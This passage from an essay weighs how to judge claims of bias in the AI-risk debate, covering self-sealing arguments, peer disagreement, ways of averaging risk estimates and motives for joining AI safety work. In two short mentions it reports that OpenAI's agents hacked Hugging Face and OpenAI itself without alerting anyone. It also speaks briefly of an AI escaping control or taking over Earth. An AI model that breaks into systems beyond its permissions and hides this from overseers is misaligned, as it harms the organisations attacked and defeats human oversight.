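Lewis's rule is hard to apply to AI risk because we can't show that 0.1% or 20% is the wrong probability of a catastrophe by 2100. Under a strict version of the rule, nobody could attribute such an estimate to bias. That would go too far, since some people surely do hold their views on AI out of habit, loyalty or self-interest. We need a way to tell when to take a claim of bias seriously.

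### When dissent counts as support

The least trustworthy explanations are self-sealing: their proponents can count every possible response, including dissent, as support for the original view. The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2011) gives many examples in *Here be Dragons*, in a chapter based on a paper he wrote with Johan Braeckman. Sigmund Freud held that his critics' repressed wishes made them resist psychoanalysis, and that their reasoned arguments were this resistance in disguise. He could therefore count both acceptance and rejection of his theory as support for it. Similarly, an author who believed in alien abductions claimed that the aliens had lulled sceptics into disbelief.

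Boudry and Braeckman distinguish two ways of protecting a theory from criticism. An immunising strategy is an argument that defenders bring in from outside the theory, while an epistemic defence mechanism is part of the theory itself. They admit that the two are often hard to tell apart, and they don't think believers usually plan either one.

The claim that doubters can't face the conclusion is an immunising strategy, because the case for AI risk doesn't imply that people will deny it. The convergence claim, however, has a built-in defence mechanism. If people who reason well tend to become worried about AI, then someone who isn't worried is less likely to reason well. The convergence claim therefore gives anyone who believes it a reason to ignore the people who could show that it is false.

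Simple probability shows why dissent should not count as support for the convergence claim. Suppose a recruiter is waiting to hear whether the arguments about AI worry a skilled forecaster. He thinks there is an 80% chance that she will end up worried if the claim is true, and a 50% chance if it is false. If he starts out 50% confident in the claim, his confidence should rise to 62% if she is worried and fall to 29% if she is not.

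She is not worried. The recruiter replies that many good reasoners avoid frightening conclusions, so her answer is consistent with the claim. He may be right, but then he should have given her a lower chance of becoming worried at the start. If he lowers it from 80% to 50%, her answer no longer counts against the claim. But if she had been worried, that would no longer have counted in its favour either, because each answer is now as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

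For both answers to support the claim, each would have to be more than 50% likely if the claim is true. That is impossible, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

People can also protect a claim by changing what it means. Boudry describes this pattern, which the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named after the medieval motte-and-bailey castle. The defenders live in the bailey, an area of pleasant but poorly defended land, and retreat to the motte, a stone tower, when someone attacks. A recruiter might say that good reasoners conclude that AI will probably cause a catastrophe. When someone mentions the superforecasters' low estimates, he says he meant only that good reasoners take the question seriously, which is much easier to defend. He can legitimately switch to the weaker claim, but the switch becomes a trick if he later cites the same agreement as evidence that a catastrophe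 is likely.

### Three tests for an account of error

An explanation of someone's mistake deserves more weight if it passes three tests:

1. There is evidence for the mistake that doesn't assume the disputed conclusion. "They must be biased, because the risk is obviously high" fails this test, and so does "they must be in a cult, because the risk is obviously tiny".
2. The explanation makes a prediction that could turn out to be false.
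3. The person offering it applies it equally to their own side.

Under the second test, scientists can still rescue a theory from awkward evidence, as they often do. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept Newton's theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Boudry treats this as legitimate, because other astronomers could look for the planet, and they found Neptune.

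The third test addresses a double standard that Lewis described. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes him as saying the Bulverist tries to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons", while we have reasons and not causes. But everyone's beliefs have causes, including those of people who are right.

Ben Garfinkel, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, offers an explanation that does well on this test. In notes posted under the name bgarfinkel, he argues that people find it harder to change their minds the longer and more publicly they have held a view. Learning that a respected person still believes what they argued for fifteen years ago therefore adds only a little evidence. This applies equally to people who have spent decades warning about AI and those who have spent decades calling the warnings hype.

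### "They did not engage"

This explanation can pass the first test, because researchers don't need to assume anything about the size of the risk to count the hours people spent on the arguments and check whether they can restate them. It is a reasonable complaint about the 2022 tournament, since many participants probably had only a few hours to consider extinction from AI.

This explanation also predicts that sceptics will become more worried when they engage properly. But the median sceptic in the 2023 debate worked for 80 hours and hardly changed their estimate, and AI researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as their colleagues. A defender can reply that 80 hours was not enough, but should then say how many hours would be. Otherwise the reply resembles another of Freud's ideas, that an unobservable quantity of sexual energy determined who became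 neurotic. Boudry notes that Freud admitted he could detect this quantity only after the illness appeared. Similarly, if the only sign of sufficient engagement is that the person ends up worried, no result could disprove the explanation.

To be consistent, worried people who say that sceptics have not engaged with the arguments for high estimates would have to ask how closely they themselves have studied the best arguments for low ones. Someone who has read thousands of pages about how AI could escape control, but only one blog post about why it might not, has not engaged with the other side as closely as they demand of sceptics.

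### "They underestimate AI progress"

There is much stronger evidence that the superforecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve. This was clear by 2025, whether or not one assumes that AI is dangerous. It is less clear that this mistake explains their low estimates of risk.

If superforecasters give lower estimates of AI risk because they expect slower progress, their estimates should rise once they expect faster progress. By 2026 they expected artificial general intelligence about as soon as experts did. Their estimate of the risk had risen for 2030 but hardly at all for 2100, so slow timelines explain at most part of the disagreement.

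The AI experts also underestimated progress, though by less than the superforecasters did. Someone worried about AI risk who thinks this error discredits the superforecasters' judgement about catastrophe should also trust the experts' judgement somewhat less.

### "They were selected for belief"

Sceptics can support this explanation with facts about how groups formed, such as the large share of effective altruists among the 2022 tournament's experts. If the explanation is right, experts recruited in other ways should be less worried. The experts on FRI's later panel were less worried, although they may also have known less about the arguments.

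Sceptical groups are also selected. FRI picked the sceptics in its 2023 debate because their estimates were low. Superforecasters earn their title mostly on short-range questions, which may favour people who expect little change. That tendency would make their forecasts less accurate if AI transforms the world.

Selection also differs from poor reasoning, because everyone in a selected group may have reasoned well. If a club admits only people who think a coin landed heads, its members' agreement is not evidence for either heads or tails. Similarly, someone who shows that a group was selected for worry about AI has a reason to ignore its unanimity, but still needs a separate argument that the risk is low.

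Selection can also affect which worries persist. bgarfinkel suggests that when people first hear of a possible threat to human survival, they may reasonably give it about a 10% chance of leading to disaster. If they can study the threat well, they usually become less worried. Climate scientists have models and historical records, while people who study misaligned AI rely on loose analogies and abstract arguments. A community that began equally worried about several dangers could therefore end up most worried about AI mainly because AI is the hardest to analyse. bgarfinkel adds that this would not make the community irrational, since a clearer understanding might also show that the danger is real.

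The charge that doubters can't face the conclusion does worst on the three tests. The usual evidence for it is only that they disagree. If it were true, they should also avoid other frightening conclusions about AI, but the superforecasters on FRI's panel gave a 70% chance of a serious AI-driven disaster by 2050, slightly more than the experts gave. A sceptic could as easily say that worried people can't face living in an ordinary century.

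### Disagreement between equals

Sometimes there is no good reason to think either side reasoned worse. Philosophers use the term epistemic peers for people who seem equally likely to be right about a question, and they disagree about how peers should respond when their answers differ.

David Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, describes two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic who work out their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Most philosophers agree that each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Christensen's earlier paper, *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), explains that this is because people don't always respond well to their evidence. Being rational includes allowing for this, and another person's answer is a useful check.

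Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) defends the equal weight view. Under this view, when you discover that someone disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should match the confidence you would have had, before thinking the question through, that you would be right if the two of you disagreed in these circumstances. For peers, that confidence is 50%.

In his main argument, Elga imagines two friends judging a long series of horse races, with no way to look up the results. Suppose that each time they disagree, one of them feels entitled to be 70% sure that she is right. After 100 disagreements she would expect to have been right about 70 times, and would conclude that she is the better judge. But she has learned only that they often disagree, which can't show who made most of the mistakes.

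Christensen adds a rule he calls Independence. Under this rule, you should not use the reasoning behind your own view of a question to decide how much to trust someone who disagrees with you about it. A worried person breaks the rule if they argue that the risk is 20%, so a sceptic who says 0.1% has made a mistake and can be ignored. A sceptic breaks it in the same way by dismissing worried people on the grounds that extinction is absurd. Independence gives a philosophical basis for the first of the three tests.

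In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Thomas Kelly rejects the equal weight view. In one of his cases, which Christensen discusses, the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, while her peer misreads it and says 80%. If they give each other equal weight, both end up at 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that both should move equally far when only one made a mistake. He thinks the original evidence still matters after people have compared opinions.

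Christensen replies that the peer's opinion is only one piece of evidence. The person who said 80% misread the original evidence, which gives him a second reason to change his mind, so he isn't fully rational even after moving to 50%. The person who said 20% has encountered misleading evidence, and he isn't irrational to take it into account.

Kelly is right that agreeing with a peer doesn't turn a bad reading of the evidence into a good one. But in a dispute about AI, both sides believe they have read the evidence correctly, so advice to stand by it would leave the sceptics near 0.1% and the worried participants near 20%.

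Independence also has a problem, which Christensen illustrates with a man in a foil hat who says that almost everyone else is deluded. If we set aside every belief he disputes, we have almost nothing left with which to judge him. Christensen answers that we should move towards someone's view only to the extent that we have good independent reasons to think they are as well informed as we are and as likely to have reasoned correctly. We have no such reasons in this man's case, but we have some in the AI debate. Many people on both sides have strong forecasting records, and the tournament's superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on questions with known answers. These records are only weak evidence of how accurate anyone's forecasts for 2100 are, but they are enough that neither side should dismiss the other as we would dismiss this man.

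### Halfway between 0.12% and 20%

Even if the two sides in the 2023 debate treated each other as equals, it isn't obvious what number lies halfway between their final medians of 0.12% and 20%.

Kelly takes equal weight to mean an ordinary average. If an agnostic gives a 50% chance that God exists and an atheist gives 10%, both should move to 30%. The same method implies that both sides in the AI debate should move to about 10%.

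Forecasters often combine probabilities by taking the geometric mean of the odds instead. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

0.0012 / 0.9988 ≈ 0.0012 and 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives about 0.0173. We convert this to a probability by dividing the odds by one plus the odds, and 0.0173 / 1.0173 is about 1.7%.

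The methods give different results because they measure distance differently. The ordinary average moves each side by about 10 percentage points, which lowers the worried side's odds by a factor of about two but raises the sceptics' odds by a factor of more than 90. The geometric mean changes both sides' odds by a factor of about 14, which moves the worried side by 18 percentage points and the sceptics by less than two.

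Whether to use the ordinary average or the geometric mean depends on the kind of error behind the disagreement. As with the two models of the future, the ordinary average makes sense if one side is right and we have no idea which. If both sides have made random errors that multiply or divide the odds, the right answer is more likely to lie between their estimates, and the geometric mean is the more natural choice.

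Giving a peer's opinion equal weight can leave someone more confident than either of them was before, rather than somewhere in between. Christensen imagines someone who is 92% confident of something and learns that a peer has separately become 91% confident. She should probably become more than 92% confident, because the peer's answer makes it less likely that she has made a mistake.

If sceptics and worried people treated each other as equals, under either method sceptics would have to raise their estimates above 1% and worried people would have to lower theirs to 10% or less. Neither side came close. Even if both had, they could still disagree about whether the result was high. An estimate of 10% counts as high whether the threshold is 1% or 10%, but 1.7% counts as high only if the threshold is 1%.

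### Choosing good reasoners by their conclusions

This assumes that people can recognise their intellectual peers without looking at their conclusions, which is difficult. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related questions, such as whether humans have souls and what rights people have. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion, however clever and well informed Beth is. Elga concludes that on controversial subjects, we tend to count people as peers only if they already agree with us.

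Christensen is less sure than Elga that Ann has no neutral way to judge Beth, because Ann may still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. But people often do judge others' reasoning in the way Elga describes. For example, someone worried about AI may meet a sceptic who also doubts that advanced systems will seek power, distrusts long theoretical arguments and expects society to adapt. To the worried person, each of these opinions looks like another mistake, which makes the sceptic seem a less capable reasoner.

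Suppose ten people reason equally well, and four of them are worried about AI. A recruiter who is also worried gets to know all ten. He is impressed by the four who agree with him and finds the other six a little careless, so when asked what good reasoners think about AI, he says that every good reasoner he knows is worried. A sceptic who meets the same ten is impressed by the six and says that no good reasoner she knows is worried. Both are being honest, but if they had agreed which of the ten were good reasoners before anyone mentioned AI, both would have reported that four out of ten were worried.

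## Whether recruits need to believe that catastrophe is likely

The worried recruiter who knows ten good reasoners could ask the six unworried ones to work on AI safety without first changing their minds. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 0.5% chance could see safety research as insurance too. If enough good reasoners accept this argument, the action version of the convergence claim could be true even if the high-estimate version is false.

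### Ten million expected deaths

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. Multiplying that number by the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone gives the expected number of deaths from it, which is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Whose estimate | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | Sceptics in the 2023 debate | 9.8 million |
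| 0.38% | Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 31 million |
| 3% | AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 246 million |
| 20% | Worried participants in the 2023 debate | 1.64 billion |

The first and last figures are somewhat too high, because the debate also counted collapses that some people would survive. Even so, the lowest figure is about 10 million deaths, or roughly 130,000 a year over the 77 years from the debate to 2100. That is about a fifth of the number malaria causes each year. By the sceptics' own estimate, then, AI is a serious problem but not obviously the most serious one.

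Many of the sceptics found their own low estimates worrying. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes one who wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". In other comments, sceptics described the danger as low at a glance but far too high given the stakes, and argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies as they would to a 25% chance. The institute doesn't say how many sceptics agreed. The median sceptic's estimate was only about an eighth of 1%, and the sceptic who wrote about governments wouldn't necessarily have changed careers.

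Nanda's *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* (2022) turned this kind of reasoning into advice for recruiters. Effective altruists often introduce extinction risk through longtermism, roughly the view that the best thing we can do today is to benefit people in the far future. Nanda, who works full-time on AI safety, cares more about people alive now than about distant generations, but he thinks this preference makes almost no difference to what he should do. He argues that it is enough to accept either that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing extinction in his lifetime or that a pandemic has at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10% to 20%, but he thought recruiters should defend only the 1%.

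He points out that people already expect bridges and planes to have failure rates far below 0.1%. If one flight in a thousand crashed, an airport with a thousand departures a day would lose about one plane a day. But nobody can measure the risk from AI the way engineers can measure how often planes crash.

Most superforecasters don't accept even Nanda's 1%. But if a 0.1% risk is enough to justify a career preventing pandemics, a 0.12% risk should be enough to justify one in AI safety, as long as the work reduces the two risks equally well.

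### How much the work reduces the risk

Expected deaths are a reason to act only if someone can prevent them. Suppose 10,000 people spend their careers on AI safety and together cut the risk by a tenth. Maya could join them, or she could keep her current job and give $20,000 a year for 40 years to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000. Her donations would save 160 people.

If the risk is 20%, the 10,000 workers prevent 164 million expected deaths, or 16,400 each, so Maya should join them. If it is 0.12%, they prevent about 98 each, so she should donate instead. The break-even point is a risk of about 0.2%. But if their work would cut the risk by only a hundredth, the break-even point rises to 2%, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is no longer high enough to favor joining.

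These numbers are invented, and one extra worker may achieve much less than the average if others are already doing the most useful tasks. The example shows that Maya needs to know how much the work helps as well as how likely catastrophe is. Surveys of AI risk have collected many estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe but hardly any of how much the work helps.

The work could even make things worse. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) argues that people who warned about superintelligent AI spread the belief that it was possible and immensely powerful, and so inspired the founding of OpenAI and other companies trying to build it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* partly motivated OpenAI's founding. It quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, who compared the situation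 to people very worried about climate change having founded the three biggest oil companies.

If safety work might backfire, believing that catastrophe is likely raises the stakes of both success and failure. The risk of backfiring is a strong objection to careless publicity and to some jobs at AI companies, but a weaker one to making software harder to hack, which would help no matter who builds the dangerous systems. Without OpenAI, other companies might also have built similar AI, perhaps a few years later.

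### The same argument for any disaster

A recruiter whose argument needs only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can make the same case for almost any disaster, since it is hard to prove that a strange event is less likely than that. *The basic argument for AI safety* argues that artificial superintelligence is not impossible, so a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. A commenter replied that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the chance for any particular one should start out very small. That starting point looks much less plausible after the AI progress of the last few years, but the original argument still bases its 1% on our inability to rule superintelligence out. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments don't worry much about alien invasions,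 though those could also end humanity.

Philosophers call the extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however low a probability you give his story, he can keep raising the number of lives until the expected benefit exceeds the value of your wallet.

Nanda's version of the argument largely avoids this because he counts people who are alive now, and there are only 8.2 billion of them. A one-in-a-trillion chance that they all die amounts to less than 0.01 expected deaths. Counting every possible future person would remove that limit.

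A person could list fifty disasters, give each a 0.1% chance and have no idea which to work on, so a recruiter needs reasons for worrying about AI that don't apply equally well to the other forty-nine. One reason is that several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes another: in 2026, swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack Hugging Face and OpenAI itself without alerting anyone. We can't tell from this whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, but we have no comparable evidence for disasters involving aliens.

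### When a high risk makes prevention less valuable

David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers, raises a stranger objection in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts for the sake of argument that the risk is high, but argues that if it stays high, humanity's future will probably be short. That would weaken the argument, made by many philosophers, that preventing extinction has astronomical value because humanity could have a very long future.

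In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. With a risk of 20% per century, that is only five centuries' worth. Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of surviving it rises by *f* × *r*, so the gain is

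*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

The risk cancels out. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2% risk.

If later centuries are more valuable than this one, perhaps because more people will live in them, work to reduce the risk is less valuable when the risk is high. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries as valuable as the present one. The tenth century is ten times as valuable as the first under linear growth and a hundred times as valuable under quadratic growth.

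| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 2% risk per century | 0.2% risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |

Thorstad thinks the best reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils", when risk is high but will soon fall and stay low. By his formula, if the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 20 centuries, even without growth. But if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only about 0.4 of a century.

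Thorstad finds the arguments for this hypothesis inconclusive. Some people expect humans to become safer by settling other planets, but he doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI that had already taken control of Earth. People who worry about AI often hope instead that humans could use the first safe superintelligent systems to guard against later dangers, which would concentrate the risk in a few decades. This adds another uncertain step to the argument, and the safety would have to last for thousands of years.

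A recruiter can avoid this dispute by counting only people alive today. Thorstad accepts that his models do little to weaken the case for work that is worth doing for their sake alone. When only they are counted, a higher risk does make the work more valuable, since cutting a 20% risk by a tenth prevents about 167 times as many expected deaths as cutting a 0.12% risk by a tenth.

### Decisions that depend on the number

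The sceptic who wanted the same response to a 1% risk and a 25% risk was right about measures that do little harm, but the difference can matter for measures that do a lot. Suppose that halting AI development for ten years would halve the risk of extinction, but would also delay medical advances that would have saved 10 million people. At a risk of 0.12%, the halt prevents about 5 million expected deaths and isn't worth it. At 1% it prevents 41 million, and at 25% about a billion, so it is worth it at either risk. If the delay would instead lead to 100 million deaths, the halt is worth it at 25% but not at 1%.

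Research into making AI safe costs far less than a halt, so people can support it without agreeing on how likely catastrophe is. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend research that reduces uncertainty and measures that help society withstand many kinds of shock. They argue that drastic measures meant to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be more like electricity or the internet. Someone who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone can't reasonably be satisfied with their proposals.

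Urgency depends on when the danger comes as well as how likely it is. A recruit who expects it in the second half of the century can finish a doctorate first. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write papers.

Someone asked to give up a good job may also want a higher probability of catastrophe than someone choosing between two similar jobs. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". According to Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Robert O'Callahan then resigned from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. But people with high estimates can still choose different jobs. According to Prospect's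 *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Evan Hubinger supported Coxon and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%, but he was still a researcher at Anthropic.

*Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* describes a similar split across the field. One camp thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, as safely as possible. The other opposes racing to build it. A recruit who is persuaded that the risk is high could still join either camp.

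### Why people join

No large survey appears to have asked safety researchers why they entered the field. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* comes closest to describing them as a group. It reports a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, recruited mostly through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Roughly two-thirds seemed to support slowing or pausing AI development, and most doubted that current research would solve alignment in time. These answers suggest serious concern, but the researchers could have developed it after joining the field.

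AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists who didn't do technical alignment work. On average, they rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, though they expected other effective altruists to rank AI risk first. Evidently, people can spend years around the arguments and think AI risk deserves some effort, but still choose to work on other problems.

Nanda says he believes the argument from extinction, but finds it easier to draw motivation from intellectual satisfaction and from the people around him, who make safety work feel important and high-status. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing, including his *Harry Potter* fan fiction, with their decision to join the field.

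Some of the newest recruits may have more ordinary reasons for joining than a belief that catastrophe is likely. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI models work internally, called safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. She and Sarah Wiegreffe had joked in a 2024 paper that people were drawn to one branch of the field because there is free pizza, students need advisers, and funders need people to fund.

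Many AI researchers support safety work without giving a high estimate of the risk. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that 72% of the 1,580 researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. A little over half put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. If that share was 55%, at least 17% wanted safety research to have a higher priority but gave a lower estimate. Field found that more than three-quarters of experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which a person can believe without giving a high estimate.

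### A broader field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On this definition, someone who stops a hospital's software from misreading scans works in AI safety and needs no opinion about extinction. They could be motivated by professional duty, like a bridge engineer who tests every cable without expecting the bridge to fall. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the definition fits poorly with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

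Narayanan thinks AI will take decades to transform society, and he devotes his career to studying its effects. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he said he was glad people were researching existential threats. He and Kapoor argue for a broader AI safety movement in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026). They think warnings about extinction are sincere but wrong, and distract from dangers that have better evidence.

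Narayanan and Kapoor agree with effective altruists that society spends far too little on preventing catastrophes. In 2019, before COVID, an international report warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Governments mostly ignored such advice. Narayanan and Kapoor think the world is even less prepared for cyberattacks than for pandemics, and that AI makes both dangers worse. Years before AI agents could hack anything, Narayanan was teaching students about attacks that could bring down essentially the whole internet.

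A recruit could work on these problems while putting the chance of extinction from AI at 0.01%. Much of the work would also help in more extreme scenarios, since an AI trying to take over would probably need to break into computers. But someone who doubts that AI systems will ever pursue goals of their own has little reason to study how to correct those goals, and if everyone in the field shared that doubt, the question would go unstudied.

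Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, raises a political version of this worry in Transformer's article on broadening the movement. He fears that a popular campaign against everything people dislike about AI would eventually drop extinction risk. Supporters of a broad movement reply that the public already ranks extinction last among its concerns about AI, so people campaigning on it may need allies to get any attention. Yudkowsky and Soares favour a limited alliance. *Keep the Coalition Large*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, welcomes people with any opinion on AI art or military drones, provided that they want to ban superintelligence.

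### Arguing openly or teaching reasoning first

If recruits don't need a high estimate, recruiters have less reason to hope that a course on reasoning will produce one. They could just explain the problem and ask for help. Katja Grace, who later led AI Impacts' surveys, recalls in *Will AI end everything?* that on her first day in America, in 2008, she met Anna Salamon, who told her to stop what she was doing and work on AI risk, and explained why. Grace wasn't convinced, but she kept thinking about it. She knew what Salamon wanted from her and could look for flaws in the argument.

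Students on a reasoning course can't make an informed decision about working on AI risk if the organisers hope to recruit them but don't say so. At the rationality camps, even the staff sometimes disagreed about whether they were recruiting. Organisers can fix this by telling applicants who pays for the course and what they hope graduates will do. But students who learn that the organisers are worried about AI also get a strong hint about what good reasoners are supposed to think. The more open a course is about recruiting, the less its graduates' opinions can show about independent convergence. Honesty should still come first, because the students are deciding what to do with their lives.

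Open argument also has problems. In a reading group, newcomers may skim the texts and accept what a confident organiser tells them. A recruiter may say that experts put the risk at 5% without mentioning how widely they disagree. Some people also dislike being recruited. Saphra compared academics' old suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

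How recruiters make the argument seems to matter. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* lists what helped in conversations with researchers, including explaining rather than trying to convince, and taking criticism seriously. Campaigners report success with a blunter approach. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, writes that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers on extinction risk, and that 112 supported its campaign. This is the group's own count, and a politician can sign a statement much more easily than an engineer can change careers. Still, the campaign is evidence that recruiters don't have to hide the subject or approach it through a class on bias.

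Either method can produce a field in which most people think alike. Nine in ten of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey were men, most were under 30, and only four called themselves conservative. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes a community in which researchers and funders often share offices, friends and partners. It warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth, and cites researchers who fear that people worried about AI will read too much into signs of "rogue" behaviour, as some scientists once did with apes that seemed to use language. A colleague who puts the risk at 0.5% would be more likely to notice that mistake.

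Recruiters who insist on a high estimate lose such colleagues. A 10% threshold would have excluded eight of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers, including Nanda, who gave 9%. A pitch that mentions only extinction can also put off people who would have helped with something else. A commenter on *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* thought presenting effective altruism this way was unfair to members who didn't find the argument convincing, and could make the movement worse at choosing causes. Nanda admitted that a movement built on his pitch might fail to notice the next important problem.

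Courses on reasoning lose a different set of potential recruits. They attract people who enjoy puzzles and arguments about probability and have a week or two to spare. A security engineer with two small children may not have time for a camp on noticing her biases, but she might well join after an hour's talk about how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face.
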